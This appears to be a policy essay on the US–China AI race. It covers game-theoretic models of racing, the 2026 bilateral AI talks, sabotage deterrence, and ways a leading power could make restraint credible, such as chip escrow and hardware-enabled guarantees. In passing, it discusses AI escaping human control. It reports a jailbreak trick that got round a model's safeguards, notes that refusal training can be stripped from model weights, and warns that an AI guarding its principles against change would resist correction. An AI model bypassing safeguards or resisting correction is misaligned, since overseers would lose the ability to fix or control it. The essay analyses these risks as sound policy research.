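Tegmark objects that racing for a lead uses up the time the lead is supposed to provide, because if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners. He thinks companies are closer to building AI that matches people at nearly all mental work than to knowing how to control it. In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also accept that AI might escape human control, and differ from him mainly in expecting to prevent it.

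### Two kinds of race

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither competed. The danger of losing control of AI can change the game. The numbers in the following illustration show how good each outcome is for the United States and then for China. The right-hand column assumes a 20% chance of a disaster worth −20 to each country if either one races.

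| | No risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the United States races | 10, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Only China races | 0, 10 | −4, 4 |
| Both race | 4, 4 | −0.8, −0.8 |

Without the risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States should therefore race in either case, and so should China, so each gets 4, although each would get 6 if both held back.

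With the risk of disaster included, each country does best by matching the other's choice. If China holds back, the United States now gets 6 by holding back too and only 4 by racing. But if it expects China to race, it should race too. Matching becomes the best choice once the risk passes about 13%. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes the same argument, though not with these numbers. It calls the situation a trust dilemma, since mutual restraint is stable if each side believes the other will hold back. It adds that a government which expects AI to bring decisive power should also expect its rivals to fear losing, so the usual reason for racing is also a reason to think a race would be very dangerous.

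A lead does help in this second kind of race. With a 20% risk, the United States has to be about 62% confident that China will hold back before holding back is the better choice. If being ahead halves what the United States would lose when China races alone, from 4 to 2, it needs to be only about 38% confident. The leader is therefore in a better position to take the first step. But in this calculation, the lead does not make China any more confident that the United States will hold back.

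The result also depends on what each government believes. A government that puts the risk at 5% will still want to race, however well Tegmark argues that it is higher. One that thinks its rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny may accept a greater risk of disaster to prevent it. Amodei and Tegmark probably disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be, as well as about the odds of losing control.

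### Will China accept limits when it is far behind?

A lead in AI gives the United States bargaining power only if Chinese leaders think the gap will stay open or widen, as Kato did in 1921 and Stalin did not in 1946. If they fear instead that someone will lose control of AI, failure would hurt both countries, and the lead would give the United States less bargaining power.

A large American lead in nuclear weapons made China less willing to join talks on limiting them. In 2020 the United States, which had more than ten times as many warheads as China, wanted China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that if the Americans came down to China's level, "China would be happy to participate the next day", but added that this was not going to happen. In August 2025 a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called China joining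 such talks "neither reasonable nor realistic", because the two countries' forces were not on the same level.

The Soviet Union similarly showed little interest in limiting its long-range missiles while it was far behind the United States, then agreed to limits in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. A country that signs a limit when it is weak may make its weakness permanent, and it has to trust the stronger country more.

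Anthropic could reply that cooperating on safety need not lock in who is ahead. China loses nothing by hearing about a dangerous accident in an American laboratory. Because Washington is ahead, it could also share useful testing methods, and it would benefit if Chinese labs used them. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

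A lead may therefore help the two countries exchange warnings and methods, though they need little help with this because both gain from it. A lead is more likely to be an obstacle when they negotiate how powerful each side's AI is allowed to become. The entente would require even more of China, which would have to stop competing.

### What the talks of 2026 produced

The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026.

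| When | Where | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Beijing summit | Plan for a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups |
| September | Trade talks in New York | First AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations |
| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | A regular dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 November | Shenzhen summit | An understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions; "minimum guardrails" |

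Few details are available. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), from the same site, notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the governments to start discussing such a commitment, though it did not expect a treaty.

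EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding on military decisions will work.

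Bessent had told CNBC that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He could fairly say that Beijing's behaviour fits this theory, since Xi did ask for more limits than Trump. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted them (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi again called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

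Xi may have had other reasons. His government keeps AI under tight control at home, so it gives up little by promising human control. It is also easy to ask for strict rules when the other side is sure to refuse. And because the United States was ahead throughout 2026, that year's events can't show what Xi would have done if it had not been. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when Biden's officials held talks on AI with China in Geneva and reached no agreement there.

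The setting of the talks also makes it hard to credit the American lead for their results. The September dialogue took place during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China could use its control of rare earths to bargain in those consultations. The United States announced new limits on China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. The leaders still reached a vague understanding on military decisions, but that is not evidence that the pressure produced it.

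In public, Chinese officials reject the idea of a coalition that sets the rules. On 28 September Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He was still willing to talk to Washington on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". On 16 November his colleague Mao Ning was asked about a declaration on AI that the United States and nine other countries had signed. The Chinese news report *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (界面, 2026) quotes Mao as calling AI "the common wealth of all humanity" and saying that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles.

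These statements show how Beijing describes the entente to other countries, though they are partly propaganda, since China restricts its own technology when that suits it. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a Western critique, agrees with part of the complaint. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules for it cannot stop at the coalition's borders. The institute wants a UN process on verification and a body, wider than any one alliance, with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

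### Attacks on AI projects

Aschenbrenner saw that China might make a last attempt to sabotage Western projects, and gave this as one reason to offer a deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if any country tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would normally respond by sabotaging the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference with the training of a model, go on to open cyber-attacks on data centres, and in the extreme case bomb them. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither side could start a nuclear war and survive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will deter every country from seeking dominance, and they warn against an American crash programme that might provoke it.

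Sabotage is a form of preventive war in which the attacker loses much less than in the usual kind. Suppose that two states would split something worth 100 evenly today, but the rival expects to get only 40 once the leader has advanced AI. The rival would lose 10 by going to war now and end up with at most 40, so it has no reason to fight. It would lose only 2 by attempting sabotage, and would keep the even split if the sabotage works. The rival should try it if the chance of success is above 20%.

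The leader can discourage sabotage by promising to retaliate. If punishment raised the rival's loss from sabotage from 2 to 10, the rival would gain nothing even if it were sure to succeed. But retaliation works less well when the lead is large, so the lead that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate also gives it the strongest reason to attack first. A rival that expects to end up with 10 instead of 40 should try sabotage if the chance of success is above 5%, or above 25% if it expects the punishment.

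Chinese leaders would have good reasons to hesitate before attacking an American project. They would have to know which one was close to success. A successful cyber-attack might delay training by only a few weeks if the company had copies of its work and other data centres. Bombing a data centre on American soil could start a nuclear war. China would also have to fear sabotage of its own projects by a country with better AI. As Mueller argues, Chinese leaders might well prefer to stay close behind and copy.

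These objections are strong against bombing but weaker against covert sabotage, which is easier to deny and to repeat. Powerful people in the United States also keep telling Beijing that time is short. In its paper, Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and says the chance to secure a lead may not last. A Chinese official who believed this would conclude that China may have only a limited time to prevent that lead.

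### Will the leader want an agreement?

Even if the first four claims are true, the argument works only if the United States wants a deal once it is ahead. In its paper, Anthropic recommends that Washington close gaps in its chip controls, stop the copying of American models and promote exports of American AI. None of these steps offers Beijing anything or commits the United States to a limit. Anthropic expects the lead to bring "leverage" over AI governance, strategic competition and trade, so a president could use all of it on trade.

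Trump's position in 2026 suggests that being ahead can be a reason to refuse limits. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. If the country's safety depends on its lead, it can't safely bargain that lead away, however large it is. Coral Bell noticed the same problem in the Cold War doctrine of negotiation from strength.

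Hughes, who offered real naval cuts in 1921, is the best example of negotiating from a lead, but he knew that Congress might never pay to finish the American ships. Private companies are paying for most American AI, so the president doesn't face the same pressure from Congress to make a deal. Voters worried about AI might push him towards one instead.

Amodei's more recent proposals partly avoid the problem. His three steps need not happen strictly in order, so Washington could start talking to China now, and he praised Washington for setting up the incident channel. But he still wants the chip controls to continue during the talks. The United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while denying it the means to catch up, so it would have to offer something else that China values.

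Tegmark would reverse the order. Each country would first adopt safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI that people can control, but could not build more powerful systems until they had shown that those would be safe too. The United States and China would then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. The plan could begin without China trusting an American promise or any government winning a race.

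Its weakness is that an unsafe medicine mostly harms the country that approves it, whereas uncontrolled AI could harm everyone. If China wrongly believed it could control such a system, American standards would not stop it from building one. Tegmark can answer that the Chinese Communist Party has as much to fear from losing control as anyone else, but the party may think losing control is less likely.

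The United States could use its lead to test whether China would slow down if it did. If it is six months ahead, it could hold back its most powerful systems for three months. If China did not slow down in that time, the United States would still be ahead, though it would have given up half of its lead. The test would work only if American companies all stopped together and each government could tell what the other's laboratories were doing.

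## How a leading AI power could make restraint believable

Suppose the United States pulls far ahead in AI and has no wish to dominate China. Chinese leaders would still have to decide whether to believe that, and they would have to decide early, while sabotaging American projects could still make a difference. Patell and Guest examine how Washington could convince them that it would never use AI to threaten their country's survival, or "trample" it. (In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, "restraint" means something else, keeping fewer military commitments abroad.)

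The commitment problem makes any promise of restraint doubtful, and the prospect of overwhelming power adds two difficulties. The first is that a cost that is large today may look trivial next to the gains from AI. If the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad as a guarantee of good behaviour, it would risk about 3% of its yearly output. If AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would equal only about 0.3% of output.

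The other difficulty is that a government's intentions may change. An election may bring in more aggressive people, or those already in power may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest's appendix gives a rule for how much of this risk a rival can accept. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units by attacking now and 100 if the leader turned aggressive. It should attack if it thinks the chance of the leader turning aggressive is above 10%. If it would lose 50 by attacking, as it might in a war between nuclear powers, it should attack only if it thinks the chance is above 50%.

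The appendix applies this rule even where the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough to deter an aggressive government. That seems to be a slip, because such a penalty would work whoever was in office. A change of government matters when the penalty is too small, or when the new leaders want dominance more than anyone expected.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

Costly signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost. Fearon described two types, tying hands and sunk costs, in the 1990s, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more.

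| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of its later behaviour | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge never to strike first with AI weapons |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | A large one-off research programme on making AI systems obey rules |
| Installment cost | Later, often in stages | None | Paying for foreign inspectors every year |
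| Reducible cost | At once | It recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving AI chips under another country's control |

A president who broke a public pledge would lose some reputation at home and abroad. Congress could increase that loss by insisting that presidents consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. American presidents now have a lot of freedom to use force, and they bombed Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without asking Congress first. They normally have to inform the intelligence committees before a covert action starts, but they can limit that notice to eight senior members of Congress or explain afterwards "in a timely fashion".

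Legislators would also have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 30 will not stop it. Other countries cannot tell from the pledge which governments are sincere, since an aggressive one would make it too, but a large enough penalty would make both kinds keep their word.

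Sunk costs are much weaker signals. Suppose a Chinese attack would do 10 units of damage to the United States, and dominance would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 10 to avoid the attack. The aggressive one would spend up to 110, because it would also be protecting its chance of dominance. Either government would be willing to spend 8, so Beijing learns nothing from seeing Washington do so. Research on making AI obey rules is an especially weak signal, since companies and governments want obedient AI anyway.

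Installment costs have the same flaw, because an aggressive government would pay them too while it waited. Inspectors might still be worth more to China than the money spent on them, because China would at least have a warning if the government expelled them.

There is some evidence that politicians notice costly signals. In an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how the members judged resolve. But resolve is a willingness to fight, and a willingness to hold back is probably harder to prove.

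Reducible costs look more promising. In Quek's experiments, every kind of signal could improve credibility when its cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. Quek's example also concerns resolve. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them at once, then recovers some of the cost if war comes because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so the leader recovers its costs by staying peaceful.

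### Leaving something valuable with a third party

The main example of how a leading power could make its restraint believable is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. The problem is deciding when to return it, because if the date were fixed, the United States could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack.

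Patell and Guest suggest that the United States deposit a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and go on using them over the internet. It would never need the chips back, so the deposit could last indefinitely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit several years after American AI passed an agreed level, giving other countries those years to catch up or negotiate.

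The deposit also has to be large enough to matter after AI has transformed the economy. A country powerful enough to overpower China might also take the deposit back by force. If the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to strike its main target and the host at the same moment, which is harder.

No country is an obvious host. American companies already have chips in the Gulf, but the United Arab Emirates needs American permission to get more, so Beijing would hardly trust it to defy Washington. A host that could defy Washington might also be tempted to seize the chips without good reason.

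### Removing the option to dominate

Under an escrow arrangement, a leader can still break its promise if it is willing to forfeit what it put in escrow. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible, whoever was in office. One version would be to build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons. Another would be to build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when the American government orders them to.

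Developers already write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their AI should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Washington could ask them to include respect for other countries' sovereignty. This would be a modest signal, but for several reasons it would be a long way from a guarantee:

- Users keep finding ways to make models do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds the model itself can cheaply remove its training to refuse. The American government might well hold it.
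- China would have to satisfy itself that the models it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. That might require tracking most of the computing power in the United States.
- An AI that refused to design weapons could still help to invent something that engineers later turned into one.
- AI systems help to build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to build a less restrained one.

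Building an AI that protects its principles from every later change could be dangerous. People may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and such a system would resist correction. Someone could also use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

Weapons could also have limits. An "active shield", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. For this to reassure China, it would have to be sure that most of the American arsenal worked this way and that nobody could remove the limits. The weapon would have to recognize an attack, even though its owner would want to fake one and an enemy would want to hide one. During negotiations, each government would push for tests that it secretly knew how to fool. A missile that disables itself on entering another country's airspace would be easier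 to build, because it only has to detect its own location.

The United States would keep its active shields, whereas Reagan offered to give the Soviet Union a defence of its own. A leader could make a similar offer with AI, giving its rivals better protection against missiles, cyber-attacks or disease. That would help them against third parties, but they would have reason to worry that the leader, having designed the system, knew its weaknesses.

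Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment. For instance, sensors that detected an American first strike might cut the power to important American military data centres. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, a complaint from one participant could bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. But a false alarm in an automatic system could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to cause one.

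With today's technology, Washington could make pledges, change the law on war powers and deposit chips abroad. Nobody can yet build an AI that reliably refuses its owner's orders, a weapon that cannot misidentify which side attacked first, or sensors that both sides would trust as a basis for punishing a superpower.

### Guarantees built into chips

Engineers might be able to build some of the missing technology into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing how the model worked.

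The same processor could enforce rules. Chips might stop working unless their owners installed an update every three months, and they might accept new rules only if several governments had signed them electronically. The United States could not then drop a rule on its own. It could start making chips without the processor, but it would need time to produce enough of them, and others might notice.

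Governments would still have to agree on what to guarantee. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two possibilities. Under a "sovereignty guarantee", the leader keeps developing AI but promises not to build technology that would threaten others, such as a defence that makes their nuclear weapons useless. Under a "balance of power guarantee", the leader also promises not to get too far ahead. That might mean limiting compute, sharing its best models, or letting each group of countries shut down much of the other's compute.

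A leader would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of its gains. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse it, because the list of banned technologies can cover only what people foresee, and by the time somebody invents something new, the follower may be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie expect followers to push for a balance of power early, while they still have the economic and military strength to insist on it.

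Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could last if the first country to break it had at most a 75% chance of winning the renewed race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was no more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance. To see why the last condition matters, suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1, losing the race 0 and a catastrophe −1. If winning is worth 1.5, breaking the agreement at those odds is worth about 0.91 on average, which is less than keeping it. If winning is worth 3, breaking it is worth about 1.9. A government that expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage might easily value winning that highly.

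Under shared control of updates, one country might secretly find a flaw that frees its chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would fix it. It would then be the only country without limits, and Aarne and Petrie admit that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. Development time is another obstacle, since Petrie and colleagues thought in April 2025 that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop.

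### What a leader could give and take back

Sharing the benefits of AI might make other countries more willing to trust a leader or accept limits on their own AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends it as a way to persuade countries that are not at the forefront of AI to join a safety treaty. How much it reassures them depends partly on which benefits they could keep if they fell out with the leader.

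| Benefit | What the leader could withdraw | What the other country would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments | Money it has already received |
| Access to models | Online accounts, at any moment, and newer versions | Any copy it can run for itself |
| Compute | Rented computers, new chips and repairs | Chips it already has, unless they need a licence to keep working |
| Security | A promise of protection, and updates to defences | Vaccines, software and equipment it already has |
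| A vote in decisions | The vote, if the leader controls the machines | A veto built into the chips, until the leader makes different ones |

Money is the simplest benefit to share, but who controls it matters as much as the amount. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional banks. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) mentions royalties and internationally governed funds. It argues that countries other than an AI company's home country also have a claim on its profits, because their workers, data and minerals helped produce them. A treaty that recognized such claims would be harder to abandon than a yearly gift. But an international body does not always protect the money from its strongest member. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States held up an IMF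 loan that Britain needed.

Giving other countries a vote could reassure them more than giving them money, because a vote might let them stop something they feared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint AI project between the United States, its allies and companies. The United States would save money, gain access to its allies' resources and find it easier to show peaceful intent, but it would have to share decisions and benefits and accept some risk of leaks. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that even a group without China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to moderate American behaviour.

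However, a country can easily lose a vote that exists only on paper. Britain's wartime right to veto American use of the atomic bomb lasted less than five years, and Britain had no means of enforcing it.

### One offer, from promise to withdrawal

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), shows what could go wrong. China would accept limits on AI, while the United States would share the benefits and stay out of Chinese affairs.

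Suppose Beijing agreed and stopped training its largest models, while Chinese hospitals, factories and laboratories used American ones over the internet. Both countries might benefit for several years. Meanwhile, China's AI researchers would move to other work and its chipmakers would lose orders, so restarting would take longer every year. Then the two governments might quarrel over Taiwan, and Washington might suspend Chinese users' accounts on the grounds that the Chinese army had been using them. China would lose the shared benefits within hours and be years behind in AI, with little power to make the United States honour the promise of noninterference.

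China could ask for better terms, such as a copy of an American model that the United States could not take back. With the chips that Petrie and colleagues propose, an American company could send an encrypted copy to computers inside China. Chinese users could run it in private, but nobody in China could copy it or remove its safeguards. China would keep that model after a quarrel with the United States but would not get newer ones. If AI were improving quickly, the copy might be badly out of date within a year.

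China would be safer still if it kept its own researchers at work and could restart its programme at short notice, or if it could shut down American chips in return. Aarne and Petrie think countries would rarely use such a veto, but that it would help those behind persuade the leader to slow down or share. Giving China this veto would go much further than Aschenbrenner proposed, because the United States would be giving up part of its lead.

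Mueller advises making rewards continuous, conditional on good behaviour, and part of a deal that neither side gains much by breaking. The first two conditions help Washington, which can stop the rewards if China cheats. But it could also stop them when China has done nothing wrong. Only the third condition, which is the hardest to meet, protects China against that.

### Objections to reassurance

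Sharing AI can spread dangerous abilities, much as Atoms for Peace helped India towards a nuclear explosion. The chips proposed by Petrie and colleagues would reduce this danger by keeping safeguards in place wherever a model ran. They could not remove it, because a chip cannot detect whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system means to repair or exploit them. Mueller warns that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also tends to make the rival more capable of attacking. Sharing money and medicines avoids most of this danger but does the least to protect a country from domination.

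Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from reassuring an adversary, though some Americans may feel that this concedes too much. They say a preventive war with China would be terrible even if America won, and that the United States would give up only the ability to trample other countries. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

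This is persuasive for pledges and laws, but less so for the strongest measures. The United States would give up a good deal of sovereignty if it put chips beyond its control or let a machine disable its weapons. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today, and they are not sure it should. They also worry that once a country can bind itself, others may pressure it into promises that go well beyond respecting sovereignty. They leave open how to prevent that, among other questions.

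Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the country seems to gain from it. Patell and Guest accept most of this objection. They cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) suggesting that reputation can make reassurances credible, but they doubt that reputation would be enough with so much at stake. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with overwhelming power might not need their help. Patell and Guest still expect some deterrent to remain, since many Americans would rather lead an admired country than a hated one.

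Patell and Guest argue that a promise of restraint by the American government could matter even though private companies build American AI, because the government can buy what the companies make and may become more closely involved with them. Beijing may also see little difference between the companies and the government. After DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

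Measures meant to reassure a rival can also alarm it. Patell and Guest propose letting more members of Congress see the Defense Department's most secret programmes when they involve weapons developed with AI. Chinese officials might conclude from such a rule that those weapons were on the way.

Patell and Guest expect any single measure to be inadequate but think that several together might be enough, though they don't estimate the chance of success. If China were certain both that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use it, they think a promise of restraint would be very hard to make believable, and would probably need both major political effort and technical breakthroughs. They consider it more realistic that China would be unsure, in which case restraint could be "particularly effective and valuable". They argue that governments should compare restraint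 with other ways to prevent a war, such as keeping AI capabilities roughly balanced from the start, but do not claim that it is the best one.
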